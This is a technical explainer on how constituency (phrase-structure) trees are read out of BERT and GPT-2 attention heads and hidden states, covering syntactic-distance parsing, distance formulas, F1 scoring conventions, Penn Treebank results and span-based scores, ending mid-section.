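# Constituency structure in the attention heads and hidden states of BERT and GPT-2, and how parsers read it out

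## Phrase structure, the two models, and how an extracted tree is scored

Constituency structure, or phrase structure, is the grouping of a sentence's words into phrases, and of those phrases into larger phrases, until one group covers the whole sentence. Linguists have annotated these structures by hand in large collections of text, which engineers have long used to train parsers, programs that assign a structure to a new sentence. BERT, which Google released in 2018, and GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, are neural language models that learned to predict words without such annotations. Fairly simple arithmetic on the numbers inside them still produces trees that partly match the linguists' annotations.

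How well an extracted tree matches the reference tree, and how much of the match can be attributed to the model, depend on which attention heads or hidden states the parser reads, how it turns them into a tree, and how the tree is scored. The scoring method alone can change the result by several points.

### Constituents and the tests for them

In the sentence "the old dog chased a cat", most speakers feel that "the old dog" belongs together and "dog chased" does not, and linguists have tests that support this intuition.

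The simplest test for a constituent, a group of adjacent words that behaves as a unit, is substitution. If a pronoun or stock phrase can replace a string of words, the string is probably a constituent. In "the old dog chased a cat", "it" can replace "the old dog" or "a cat", and "did so" can replace "chased a cat", but nothing can replace "dog chased". The movement test checks whether the string can move to another place in the sentence, as in "it was a cat that the old dog chased" or the less natural "chase a cat the old dog certainly did". Another test is whether the string can stand alone, usually as the answer to a question. "The old dog" answers "who chased a cat?" and "a cat" answers "what did the old dog chase?", but no question has "dog chased" as its answer.

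The tests do not always agree. "Old dog" passes a version of the substitution test, because "one" can mean "old dog" in "this old dog chased a cat and that one slept". But "old dog" cannot move away from "the", and it makes a poor answer by itself, so grammarians disagree about whether it is a constituent. Most of this research scores its trees against the Penn Treebank (PTB), a hand-annotated corpus of English news. Its annotators generally put the determiner, adjective and noun side by side in one flat noun phrase, without marking groups like "old dog". The example sentence then has the structure ((the old dog) (chased (a cat))).

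A constituency tree is a diagram of this nesting. Each constituent in the tree is a label, such as "noun phrase", paired with the set of word positions it covers. These positions need not be adjacent. *Exploiting Pre-trained Encoder-Decoder Transformers for Sequence-to-Sequence Constituent Parsing* (Fernández-González and Outeiriño Cid, 2026) gives the example "What should I do?", where the verb phrase consists of "what" and "do", separated by two words. The standard PTB benchmark and the usual methods for BERT and GPT-2 leave out such gaps.

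A dependency tree of the same sentence has no phrases, only links between words. "Chased" governs "dog" and "cat", "dog" governs "the" and "old", and "cat" governs "a". Some phrases can be recovered from these links, since "dog" plus everything below it gives "the old dog". The verb phrase "chased a cat" can't be recovered this way, because everything below "chased" includes the subject too. Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020) explain in *Syntax Representation in Word Embeddings and Neural Networks* that researchers score a dependency tree by the share of words attached to the right governor, and a constituency tree by how many of its phrases are correct, so a good dependency score for BERT doesn't translate into a constituency score.

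English constituency trees tend to branch to the right. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2020), in *Are Pre-trained Language Models Aware of Phrases?*, attribute this to English being a head-initial language, in which a word tends to come before the phrase it selects, as in "eat food" or "to Canada". When the selected phrase also begins with a selecting word, the phrases nest on the right, as in (tried (to (eat food))). In a purely right-branching tree, every split separates the first word from the rest, which form one constituent. English departs from this pattern mainly in its subjects, which come at the front of the sentence and often contain several words.

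### What a researcher can read inside BERT and GPT-2

Both models are transformers, neural networks that process text in a stack of layers. The base versions, which most of these experiments use, have 12 layers. Each layer uses the vectors from the layer below to compute a new vector of 768 numbers for each word, called the word's hidden state. A six-word sentence therefore has 72 hidden states.

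Attention heads, 12 to a layer and 144 in all, mix information between words. For each word, a head computes weights over the words of the sentence. These weights, called the word's attention distribution, sum to 1 and determine how much each word in the sentence contributes to the update. The distributions for all the words form a square matrix, with a row for each attending word and a column for each word attended to. The larger versions that Kim and colleagues tested have 24 layers with 16 heads each, and vectors of 1,024 numbers.

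The two models differ in the shape of this matrix because they learned different tasks. BERT learned to fill in masked words from the context on both sides, so any word can attend to any other and the matrix is full. GPT-2 learned to predict the next word, which would be trivial if it could see later words. Its matrix is therefore lower-triangular, meaning row *i* has zeros in every column after *i*. For the example sentence, counting one token per word, a BERT head has 36 weights that can differ from zero and a GPT-2 head has 21.

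In GPT-2 the first word always attends entirely to itself. Nothing GPT-2 computes at "old" can depend on whether "dog" comes next, so any sign that the two words belong together can appear only at "dog" or later. By contrast, BERT's vector for "old" can already reflect "dog".

Both models split rare words into pieces called subwords, so "labradoodle" might occupy three rows and three columns of an attention matrix, while a constituency tree needs a single unit for the word. For hidden states, Kim and colleagues averaged the vectors of a word's pieces, and they found no gain from using only the first or last piece. The rows of an attention matrix can also be averaged, since the average of several rows that sum to 1 still sums to 1. Columns should be added instead. If "chased" puts weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 on the three pieces of "labradoodle", it puts 0.4 on the word, whereas averaging would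 give only about 0.13. BERT also adds a marker before and after each sentence, and these markers receive some of the attention weight, so a method has to either keep their columns or drop them and rescale the rest.

BERT and GPT-2 are small and old by 2026 standards, but the literature still relies on them, especially BERT. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 articles from up to July 2025 on syntactic knowledge in transformer language models and records 3,074 results. BERT alone accounts for 30% of the results, BERT plus its variants for 58%, and the four most studied models (BERT, GPT-2, and BERT's relatives RoBERTa and mBERT) for 62%. The review gives no separate figure for GPT-2, but if the variants include RoBERTa and mBERT, GPT-2 accounts for at least 4%. Only 13% of the studies look at both models that read in both directions, like BERT,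 and models that read only left to right, like GPT-2. Another 59% look only at the first type and 28% only at the second.

The share of this work that concerns constituency is harder to estimate because Graichen and colleagues group constituency and dependency parsing into one category, which is among the most studied of their eleven. A much smaller and older sample gives a rough idea. Of the seven studies of attention heads that Limisiewicz and Mareček tabulated in 2020, five looked for dependency trees and two for constituency trees, and one of those two examined translation models.

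The review also gives some reason to be cautious about the general verdict. Of 147 studies that trained classifiers on model internals, 85% reported finding syntactic information, but Graichen and colleagues acknowledge that publication bias may have raised this figure. In addition, 81% of the methods in the literature only observe the model, and few studies change something inside it to see whether its predictions change.

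### From numbers to a tree

A readout is a procedure that turns these internals into a tree, and it has three stages. The researcher first picks a quantity to read, such as the attention distributions of head 4 in layer 9. The second stage turns that quantity into scores, which can be syntactic distances (one number for each gap between neighbouring words) or span scores (one number for each stretch of words that might be a constituent). Finally, a parsing algorithm builds one tree from the scores, for instance by splitting the sentence at its largest distance and then splitting each part the same way. A different choice at any stage can produce a different tree from the same model, so whether a tree is good or bad may depend on the readout as well as the model.

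Readouts also differ in whether they learn from annotated trees. A zero-shot readout has no trained parameters. Kim and colleagues' readout, for example, computes the distance between two words by applying a standard formula to their vectors or attention distributions. A probe is a small model trained on many sentences with known trees to predict the annotation from frozen hidden states.

"Zero-shot" is a slightly generous name, because Kim and colleagues used annotated sentences to choose a setting. For one base model, they had 348 combinations to choose from, made up of 12 layers of hidden states with three distance formulas, and 12 attention heads plus their average in each of 12 layers with two more formulas. They chose among these by scoring each on the roughly 1,700 annotated sentences in section 22 of the PTB. This is a far weaker use of annotation than fitting thousands of weights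 to the 40,000 or so training sentences.

One of their experiments shows what training on gold trees adds. It used XLNet, a transformer of the same generation as BERT and GPT-2, and the F1 scale from 0 to 100 that the next part explains. The best zero-shot readout scored 40.1. A probe, consisting of a single linear layer trained on gold trees with XLNet frozen, scored 65.1 on XLNet's best layer and 58.0 on its worst. On an XLNet with random weights, zero-shot readouts scored about 20 and the probe scored 41.2. Pre-training therefore added about 20 points to the zero-shot readout and 24 to the probe, and most of the gap between the two methods came from the annotated trees.

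### Grading one sentence

The usual grade is F1. Shayegh, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Ensemble Distillation for Unsupervised Constituency Parsing*, state the version in common use. Precision is the share of the extracted tree's constituents that are also in the gold tree (the linguists' annotation), and recall is the share of the gold tree's constituents that the extracted tree contains. F1 is their harmonic mean. With *m* matching constituents, *p* proposed ones and *g* gold ones, it simplifies to

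$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2m}{p+g}$$

Limisiewicz and Mareček's survey swaps the definitions of precision and recall, but this does not change F1, because *p* and *g* enter the formula in the same way.

The gold constituents of "the old dog chased a cat" are (the old dog), (chased a cat) and (a cat). Scoring leaves out the whole sentence and the single words, because every possible tree contains them and counting them would inflate scores. Here is how three trees score.

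| Tree | Constituents it proposes | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold structure plus (old dog) | (the old dog), (old dog), (chased a cat), (a cat) | 3/4 | 3/3 | 0.86 |
| Right-branching | (old dog chased a cat), (dog chased a cat), (chased a cat), (a cat) | 2/4 | 2/3 | 0.57 |
| Left-branching | (the old), (the old dog), (the old dog chased), (the old dog chased a) | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0.29 |

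If the free points counted, the right-branching tree's score would rise from 0.57 to 0.86, with nine matches among eleven proposed and ten gold constituents. Its two real mistakes would then have much less effect on the score.

The first tree in the table contains every constituent the annotators marked but still scores below 1. The common parsing algorithms split every constituent into exactly two parts, and a binary tree over *n* words always contains *n* − 2 constituents besides the whole sentence and the single words. A six-word sentence therefore gets four, while the gold tree here has three. The extra one, "old dog", counts as an error, even though many linguists would defend it.

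Over the whole PTB test set, the same effect caps the score of every binary method. Shayegh and colleagues calculate the best possible binary F1 as 83.3, and Yamaki, Mochihashi and colleagues (2026), in *Holographic Neural PCFG for Unsupervised Parsing*, as 84.3. The one-point gap presumably reflects preprocessing differences. If recall is perfect, an F1 of 84 corresponds to a precision of roughly 73, so a little over a quarter of the constituents in even the best binary trees are missing from the annotation. The maximum also varies by treebank. Yamaki and colleagues give 56.7 for German and 91.1 for Korean, so raw scores from the two are not comparable.

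### Grading a whole test set

Papers compute F1 over a test set in two ways. Sentence-level F1 is the average of the F1 scores of the individual sentences. Corpus-level F1 is computed once, from the total numbers of matched, proposed and gold constituents across all sentences.

Suppose the test set had two sentences, the example and "she chased a cat". The right-branching tree gets the short sentence right, with two proposals and two matches. Averaging 0.57 and 1.00 gives a sentence-level F1 of 0.79. Pooling the counts gives four matches from six proposed and five gold constituents, for a corpus-level F1 of 0.73. The sentence-level score counts short and long sentences equally, and short sentences are easy for simple trees. A paper that compares its own sentence-level score with someone else's corpus-level score can therefore appear to have better trees when it does not. Shayegh and colleagues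 average by sentence, for example, while *Tree-Averaging Algorithms for Ensemble-Based Unsupervised Discontinuous Constituency Parsing* (2024) reports corpus-level scores.

Punctuation is another choice of this sort. Kim and colleagues delete it before parsing, which raises the score of the right-branching baseline. If "the old dog chased a cat" keeps its final full stop, the right-branching tree's score drops from 0.57 to zero, because each of its constituents then ends in the full stop, whereas the PTB attaches a final full stop directly to the sentence as a whole. A scorer that parses with punctuation and then strips it from the finished tree restores the score. Kim and colleagues name deletion as one reason that right-branching trees passed 50 on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs that they used as another test set. The other reason is that MNLI's sentences are much shorter than the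 PTB's. MNLI's gold trees also come from an automatic parser. Deletion has a drawback for the language models as well, since BERT and GPT-2 were trained on text with punctuation, and sentences without it differ slightly from that text.

Even with all this held fixed, F1 measures how many constituents are right but not which ones. Shayegh and colleagues took three different unsupervised parsers, each scoring between 59 and 61 against the PTB, and scored their trees against one another. The agreement was only 56 to 64. Three training runs of a single parser agreed at about 74, so the low figures were not just noise from training. Accuracy also varies by phrase type in Kim and colleagues' baselines. Right-branching trees recover 71% of verb phrases and 68% of subordinate clauses, which in English tend to run to the end of the sentence, but only 24% of noun phrases, about the same as random trees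 (23%).

### What counts as a high score

The sentence-level scores below are all on the PTB test set, without punctuation.

| Trees | F1 |
|---|---|
| Left-branching | 8.7 |
| Random | 18.1 |
| Balanced (each constituent split in the middle) | 18.5 |
| Zero-shot readout from an untrained XLNet | 19.6 to 20.1 |
| Right-branching | 39.4 |
| Best unsupervised parser in Yamaki and colleagues' comparison | 68.1 |
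| Ensemble of seven unsupervised parsers, Shayegh and colleagues | 70.4 |
| Best possible binary tree | 83.3 to 84.3 |

Right-branching trees score 39.4, nearly half of what a perfect binary parser could get, even though the rule that builds them ignores the words. An extracted tree that scores 35 is well above chance but below that rule. Which comparison matters depends on whether the readout includes a preference for right-branching trees.

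Right-branching trees also score well because of English word order more than anything general about parsing. Yamaki and colleagues report that in Japanese, where verbs come last, right-branching trees score 9.8 and left-branching trees 29.4. In Basque and Hungarian, the two scores are within three points of each other, and neither exceeds 18.

The dedicated unsupervised parsers in the table learn from raw text without annotated trees but, unlike BERT and GPT-2, are trained to parse. Yamaki and colleagues' parser induces a probabilistic grammar, a set of rewrite rules with probabilities. Trained only to assign the text a high probability, it reaches 64.6. The 68.1 comes from a training signal that draws on paraphrases written by a large language model, so that result does not strictly come from raw text alone. Shayegh and colleagues' ensemble looks for the tree that agrees best with the output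 of its seven members. Its best variant, which combines the best run of each member and then trains a further parser on the result, reaches 72.8. "Unsupervised" needs the same caveat as "zero-shot", because the member parsers used an annotated development set for validation.

Supervised parsers, which train on the PTB's own annotated trees, score in the mid-90s. Fernández-González and Outeiriño Cid list parsers built on BERT at about 95.6 to 95.9, their own new parser at 96.24, and the best at 96.40. The best score dates from 2020, so supervised parsing of English news has hardly improved in six years. These scores are not directly comparable with those in the table, because a constituent counts as correct only if its label is right as well as its words, and because the parsers do not have to produce binary trees, which makes their ceiling 100. The scores show that BERT's hidden states are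 an excellent starting point for a parser that then trains on 40,000 annotated sentences, which is a much weaker claim than that the tree can be read directly from the hidden states.

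## Trees from the distance between neighbouring words

In some attention heads, neighbouring words of one phrase often have similar attention distributions, and the distributions change where the phrase ends. In such a head, "the", "old" and "dog" might all put most of their weight on "dog", while "chased" puts most of its weight on "cat". Kim and colleagues' 2020 readout measures how much each word's distribution differs from the next word's and splits the sentence where the difference is large.

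A word's row determines what the head adds to its vector, so two words with identical rows get identical updates. Kim, Li and Lee (2020), in *Multilingual Chart-based Constituency Parse Extraction from Pre-trained Language Models*, a follow-up by two of the same authors, use this to offer a plausible intuition for the pattern. They expect similar rows inside a constituent because these make the vectors of its words more alike in the layers above.

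### One number for each gap

The idea of describing a tree by one number for each gap between neighbouring words came from a different kind of model than BERT and GPT-2. In *Neural Language Modeling by Jointly Learning Syntax and Lexicon*, Shen, Lin and colleagues (2017) trained a language model with a small extra network that assigned a number, the syntactic distance, to each pair of neighbouring words. These distances controlled how far back the model could attend when it predicted the next word. The hypothesis was that words in the same constituent are more closely related than words in different constituents, and that a single number can express how close. The network learned the distances from the language model's prediction errors, so it needed no annotated trees.

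A year later, *Straight to the Tree* (Shen, Lin and colleagues, 2018) defined syntactic distance exactly. A single word has height 0, and a constituent is one higher than its tallest part. Each gap between neighbouring words has the height of the smallest constituent that contains both words. Any list of numbers that ranks the gaps in the same order as these heights is a valid list of syntactic distances for the tree. In ((the (old dog)) (chased (a cat))), the heights of the five gaps are 2, 1, 3, 2 and 1, so the list 20, 10, 30, 20, 10 is also valid.

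Their 2018 parser learned to predict these distances, along with phrase labels, from the PTB's annotated trees. It reached a labelled F1 of 91.8, close to the best single parsers of the time. One number per gap between words can evidently encode nearly all of a tree, so when a distance-based readout does badly, inaccurate distances are a more likely cause than the format.

"Syntactic distance" has another meaning in the literature on dependency trees. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025), it is the number of links on the path between two words in the dependency tree. By that count, "dog" and "chased" are one link apart, and "the" and "old" are two apart because their path runs through "dog". A constituency distance should instead be larger between "dog" and "chased" than between "the" and "old".

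### Computing the distances

For a sentence of words $w_1, \dots, w_n$, Kim and colleagues compute

$$d_i = f\big(g(w_i),\, g(w_{i+1})\big), \qquad i = 1, \dots, n-1$$

Here *g* fetches something the model holds for a word, either its hidden state at a chosen layer or its attention distribution in a chosen head. The function *f* measures how far apart two such things are. For hidden states *r* and *s* there are three choices:

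$$\text{cosine: } 1 - \frac{r \cdot s}{\lVert r\rVert\,\lVert s\rVert} \qquad \text{L1: } \sum_k |r_k - s_k| \qquad \text{L2: } \sqrt{\sum_k (r_k - s_k)^2}$$

The cosine distance depends only on the directions of the two vectors, while L1 and L2 also respond to their lengths. Attention distributions *p* and *q* call for measures designed for probabilities:

$$\text{Jensen-Shannon: } \sqrt{\tfrac12 \sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{m_k} + \tfrac12 \sum_k q_k \ln\frac{q_k}{m_k}}, \quad m = \tfrac12(p+q)$$

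$$\text{Hellinger: } \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\sqrt{\sum_k \big(\sqrt{p_k} - \sqrt{q_k}\big)^2}$$

Two of the formulas printed in the 2020 paper differ from these, which matters to anyone reimplementing the method. The printed cosine formula gives a similarity instead of a distance, so it is large when the vectors agree. The printed Hellinger formula has an exponent of 1/2 where a square belongs.

The Jensen-Shannon distance compares each distribution with the average of the two. If it compared *p* with *q* directly, the logarithm would become infinite wherever one of them is zero and the other isn't. This would happen at every gap in GPT-2, because the earlier word can never attend to the later one.

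Take invented rows for the first two words of "the old dog chased a cat", with columns in sentence order:

| | the | old | dog | chased | a | cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row for "the" | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Row for "old" | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

Columns where the two rows agree contribute nothing, because the logarithm of 1 is 0. The two remaining terms for "the" are 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.25) = −0.045 and 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.25) = 0.055, which sum to 0.010. The sum for "old" has the same two terms in the opposite order. The average of the two sums is 0.010, and its square root gives a distance of 0.10. The Hellinger distance between these rows is also 0.10.

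Both distances are 0 for identical rows and reach their maximum for rows with no overlap. The maximum is 1 for Hellinger and about 0.83 for Jensen-Shannon with natural logarithms. Changing the base of the logarithm or leaving out the final square root would change the distances but not their order, so the tree would be the same.

### Splitting at the largest distance

The parsing algorithm comes from *Straight to the Tree*. It finds the largest distance in the sentence and splits there, then does the same inside each part until only single words remain. Suppose the distances for the example sentence are as follows (these too are invented):

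| Gap | the / old | old / dog | dog / chased | chased / a | a / cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.05 |

The largest distance is 0.40, so the first split separates "the old dog" from "chased a cat". Within "the old dog", the larger distance is 0.10, which separates "the" from "old dog". Within "chased a cat", it is 0.22, which separates "chased" from "a cat". The resulting tree, ((the (old dog)) (chased (a cat))), has an F1 of 0.86 and differs from the gold tree only in the extra constituent "old dog".

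Six words have five gaps, which can be ranked in 120 ways, but there are only 42 binary trees over six words, so different rankings can give the same tree. In the example, swapping 0.10 and 0.22 does not change the tree, because the algorithm never compares a gap on the left of the first split with one on the right. A stretch of words becomes a constituent exactly when the distance at each of its edges is larger than every distance inside it. A stretch that starts or ends the sentence has only one edge to check. "Chased a cat" is a constituent because 0.40 is larger than both 0.22 and 0.05.

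If the distances shrink steadily from left to right, the algorithm always splits off the first word, and the tree is purely right-branching. If the distances are all equal, the tree depends on how the program breaks ties. A program that picks the first of several equal maxima also returns the right-branching tree.

### Scores on the Penn Treebank

The table below gives sentence-level F1 on the PTB test set, without the bias towards right-branching trees that Kim and colleagues add in other experiments. The first column of scores comes from their own experiments. The second comes from a later comparison in *Heads-up! Unsupervised Constituency Parsing via Self-Attention Heads* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2020), which includes the same top-down method.

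| Trees | Kim and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 32.4 | 32.6 |
| BERT-large | 34.2 | 36.7 |
| GPT-2 | 37.1 | 35.4 |
| GPT-2 medium | 39.4 | 37.8 |
| Right-branching | 39.4 | 39.4 |

None of the four models beats the right-branching rule, and only GPT-2 medium matches it, in one of the two columns. Scores differ by up to 2.5 points between the columns, and GPT-2 and BERT-large swap order, so a difference of two or three points between models is too small to rank them reliably. All four models beat random trees, which score 18.1, by a much wider margin.

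Each model's score comes from the setting that did best on the annotated development set. For BERT-base, this was the average of all the heads in layer 9, and for GPT-2 it was a single head, also in layer 9. The search covered 888 settings for a large model and 348 for a base model. Taking the best of so many could raise the score by luck, but the untrained XLNet, which Kim and colleagues searched in the same way, scored only about two points above random trees at its best. The rest of the trained models' advantage over random trees must therefore come from training.

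That control is weaker evidence for GPT-2, because its triangular attention matrix tends to make even a head of no linguistic value produce right-branching trees. A head that spreads each word's attention evenly over the word itself and everything before it has rows (1, 0, 0, …), (1/2, 1/2, 0, …), (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, …) and so on, with the difference between neighbouring rows shrinking each time. For a six-word sentence, the Jensen-Shannon distances between neighbouring rows are 0.46, 0.36, 0.31, 0.27 and 0.25. The algorithm therefore splits off the first word every time, and the head would score 39.4 on the PTB without having learned anything about English.

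*Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (2019) shows a GPT-2 head of nearly this kind, which spreads its attention roughly evenly across all previous tokens. An untrained GPT-2 would also lean towards right-branching trees, since small random weights make attention nearly even, so a fair control for GPT-2 might well score above 20. XLNet doesn't have this problem, because each word can attend in both directions when it processes a complete sentence. The right-branching bias may explain part of GPT-2's lead over BERT in the first column, though the phrase types below show that the heads Kim and colleagues selected do not just produce right-branching trees.

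### Why attention did better than hidden states

Kim and colleagues got the best results from attention distributions in seven of the eight models they tested, and from hidden states in the eighth, XLNet-large. They concluded that attention gives clearer syntactic evidence than hidden states to a method that involves no training. For this reason, the later papers by Kim, Li and Lee and by Li and colleagues use only attention.

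This may be because a hidden state has to hold all the model's information about a word, including its identity, its meaning in context and its position in the sentence. "The" and "old" differ in most of these respects although they belong to the same phrase, and a distance formula adds up all the differences, whether or not they concern phrase structure. An attention distribution records only which words the head draws on, so if the head draws on words by phrase, little else affects the distance.

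On this account, the hidden states also contain the information, but an untrained formula cannot isolate it. The linear probe on XLNet's hidden states supports this, since it beat the best zero-shot readout by 25 points.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found another problem with comparing hidden states directly. A few of the 768 numbers in each vector have such large values or high variance that they dominate cosine and Euclidean (L2) distances. When Timkey and van Schijndel deleted the most dominant number from BERT's vectors at layer 11, the new cosine similarities explained under 5% of the variance in the old ones. When they deleted three numbers from GPT-2's last layer, the new similarities explained 23%. These dominant numbers track punctuation and the word's position in the text, and they affect the model's predictions much less than they affect the distances.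 The problem hardly exists in the earliest layers. Rescaling every number to the same mean and variance fixes it and makes the similarities match human judgements of word similarity better. Timkey and van Schijndel did not test parsing, so it is unknown whether rescaling would let hidden states match attention at that task.

Attention also did better than hidden states partly because it was tried in more settings. Of the 348 settings for a base model, 312 used attention and 36 used hidden states. A search over 144 heads can find one specialised head, while each layer has only one set of hidden states. The larger number of settings cannot fully explain the result for BERT-base, because its best setting averaged the heads of a layer instead of using a single head.

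### Which phrases the trees get right

Trees extracted from GPT-2 medium and right-branching trees have the same overall F1 of 39.4, but they get largely different constituents right. Kim and colleagues found that trees from language models recover more noun phrases and adverb phrases than right-branching trees do, and far fewer verb phrases and subordinate clauses.

Li and colleagues report the same profile for BERT-base, using a readout that combines many heads and scores whole stretches of words. Their figures give an idea of the size of the differences (the percentage of gold phrases of each type that the trees contain):

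| Phrase type | Right-branching | BERT-base, Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Noun phrase | 24 | 49 |
| Adverb phrase | 38 | 69 |
| Adjective phrase | 27 | 40 |
| Prepositional phrase | 42 | 42 |
| Subordinate clause | 68 | 36 |
| Verb phrase | 71 | 30 |

Phrase length accounts for much of this. Noun phrases and adverb phrases are often two or three words long, whereas an English verb phrase or subordinate clause commonly runs to the end of the sentence. Under the rule given earlier, a two-word phrase in the middle of a sentence appears in the tree only if the distance between its words is smaller than the distances at its two edges. A ten-word verb phrase at the end of a sentence appears only if the distance at its left edge is larger than all nine distances inside it. If the distances were random, the two-word phrase would appear one time in three, the ten-word verb phrase one time in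 ten, and a ten-word phrase in the middle of the sentence one time in 55.

One large distance in the wrong place is enough to break up a long phrase. In "the old dog chased a cat that had stolen its dinner", the verb phrase runs from "chased" to the end. The readout finds it only if the attention distributions differ more between "dog" and "chased" than between "cat" and "that", where a new clause begins. Both are major boundaries, and comparing the attention distributions of two neighbouring words doesn't show which boundary is higher in the tree. The right-branching rule recovers this verb phrase because it splits off "the", "old" and "dog" one at a time, leaving the verb phrase.

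Kim, Li and Lee found a similar split in several languages with XLM-R, a multilingual relative of BERT. Their trees contained more than half of the noun phrases in every language they checked, but did relatively poorly on verb phrases. They suggest that the method detects small pieces of a sentence well but may struggle with its overall structure. Short phrases are easier to match by chance, which explains some but not all of the advantage on noun phrases. Random trees recover 23% of English noun phrases, while BERT's trees recover 49%.

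The abstract of Kim and colleagues' paper reports that pre-trained models outperform other approaches at marking off adverb phrases. Very high recall on these phrases can add little to F1, because multi-word adverb phrases such as "far too slowly" are rare. *Have Attention Heads in BERT Learned Constituency Grammar?* (Luo, 2021) gives recall figures for adverb phrases that each equal a whole number divided by 286, so the PTB test set probably contains 286 of them, or about one for every eight sentences.

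Luo ran the neighbour-distance method on every attention head of BERT-base and RoBERTa-base, with the added right-branching bias, and recorded the best recall of any head on each phrase type. BERT's best head for noun phrases found 46% of them, and its best head for adverb phrases found 65%. Even with the bias, no head recovered more verb phrases than plain right-branching trees did. The best single BERT head had an F1 of 39.47, compared with 39.46 for right-branching trees. Luo concludes that individual heads have learned parts of constituency grammar but none has learned all of it. When a word is split into pieces, Luo averages the pieces' attention columns instead of adding them, which may have lowered the heads' scores.

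### Which layers work best

For both BERT-base and GPT-2, the best setting was in layer 9 of 12. In Luo's experiments, the average BERT head did better in the higher layers than in the lower ones, whereas GPT-2's scores decline in the upper layers in Kim and colleagues' curves. Luo also found that RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but a different training recipe, did best in the middle layers.

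With other readouts, the useful layers of BERT-like models are roughly the same. Kim, Li and Lee found that the 20 best heads in XLM-R were in layers 6 to 12 for all nine languages they tested. *Unsupervised and Few-shot Parsing from Pretrained Language Models* (2022) learned one weight for each of BERT's heads from a few annotated sentences. The heads in layers 7 to 12 received larger weights than those in layers 1 to 5, but the first head of layer 9 received almost no weight. A good layer can contain useless heads, so a single score per layer is a poor guide to any particular head.

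The reason for GPT-2's decline is less clear. One likely reason is that its last layers have to turn the vector at each word into a prediction of the next word, so the vector at "the" increasingly concerns the word that follows. BERT's upper layers don't have to make this shift, since BERT can already see most of the words it processes in training. *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* also reports that GPT-2's deepest layers attend to the most distant words, which may blur the local contrasts that a comparison of neighbours depends on. Nobody has tested either explanation against the parsing scores.

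Further training on a specific task changes the upper layers too. Luo trained BERT and RoBERTa on natural language inference, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and the average parsing score of the upper layers' heads rose. Training the models to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing lowered that score. The lower layers barely changed with either task. The score of BERT's best head moved by at most half a point, from 39.5 to 40.0, so the training affected the average head but hardly changed the best tree BERT can supply.

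### Two words for every decision

The method's main weakness is that its formula computes the distance at a gap from only the two words beside it. Kim, Li and Lee name this as the limitation they set out to remove. When a ten-word stretch is split in two, the other eight words affect the decision only through whatever the model has already mixed into the representations of the two words at the split.

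One wrong distance can change much of the tree. Suppose the distance between "old" and "dog" in the example were 0.42 instead of 0.08, perhaps because "old" is a rare sort of adjective for this head and has an unusual row. The first split would then fall between "old" and "dog", giving the tree ((the old) (dog (chased (a cat)))). The F1 would drop from 0.86 to 0.57, the same as for the right-branching tree. Later splits could not recover "the old dog", because they only divide the parts further.

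Shen and colleagues, in 2018, presented distance-based parsing as free of compounding errors, since the parser estimates each distance independently and a mistake at one gap does not distort the estimate at the next. Li and colleagues criticise the same procedure as a greedy search that ignores most possible subtrees. Both descriptions are fair. In the example, the bad distance does not affect the other four, but the algorithm cannot detect that "the old" makes a poor constituent, because it never scores stretches of words. Strictly speaking, greediness is not the problem, since a given ranking of distances fits only one tree and the algorithm always finds it.

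GPT-2 processes a sentence from left to right, so its distance between two neighbouring words depends only on those words and the ones before them. In BERT, the distance may also depend on later words, such as those in a relative clause at the end of the sentence.

Researchers still compare neighbouring words in newer models, but to study units larger than phrases. *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (2026) measures the cosine distance between consecutive hidden states in Qwen3-4B as the model processes stories. The distance peaks immediately after a sentence boundary. Qwen3-4B also reads from left to right, so a peak at the first word of the new sentence is expected. Sentence boundaries are an easy case because punctuation marks them, and the experiment does not build trees.

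Newer parsing methods mostly use signals other than the distance between neighbouring words. The recent methods for pretrained models that Yamaki and colleagues list use trained versions of linguists' constituency tests, shifts in a frozen masked language model's representations when the context changes, or word sequences that recur across paraphrases. All of these draw evidence from a whole candidate phrase. Kim, Li and Lee also moved to whole phrases but kept the attention distributions and distance formulas. They compare all the words in a candidate phrase with one another and use chart parsing, an exact search over all binary trees, to find the best tree.

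## Trees from scores for whole spans

For a six-word sentence, an attention head produces six rows, which form 15 pairs. The neighbour-distance method compares only the five pairs that are rows of adjacent words. In a 20-word sentence, it compares 19 of 190 pairs. A span score, which rates a whole stretch of words, can also use the other pairs. For example, to judge whether "chased a cat" is a unit, a parser can compare "chased" with "cat" as well as with "a".

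### Runs of words that attend to the same token

Early work on span scores used translation models. In the encoder of a translation transformer, each token can attend to source tokens on both sides, so the attention matrices are full, like BERT's. The encoder is trained on translation instead of on filling in masked words.

Mareček and Rosa (2018), in *Extracting Syntactic Trees from Transformer Encoder Self-Attentions*, took an English-to-German encoder with six layers of 16 heads. They averaged the heads in each layer and combined the layers, to estimate how much each input token contributes to each position at the top. With *w*[*x*, *y*] as the weight of token *y* at position *x*, they scored the span from word *i* to word *j* as

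$$\text{score}(i,j) = \frac{\sum_{x=i}^{j}\sum_{y=i}^{j} w[x,y]}{j-i+1}$$

Since each row of weights sums to 1, a span's score is the average share of attention that its words give to one another. They split the sentence where the product of the two parts' scores was largest, then repeated this within each part. Inspecting the results for 42 PTB sentences, they found that clauses, noun phrases and shorter verb phrases were often correct, but they reported no F1.

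A year later, *From Balustrades to Pierre Vinken* (Mareček and Rosa, 2019) based the score on a pattern found in about two thirds of the heads. Several consecutive words put nearly all their attention on the same token, appearing as a vertical bar in a plot of the matrix. These runs often looked like phrases, and a short run in one head would sit inside a longer run in another, like a small phrase inside a larger one.

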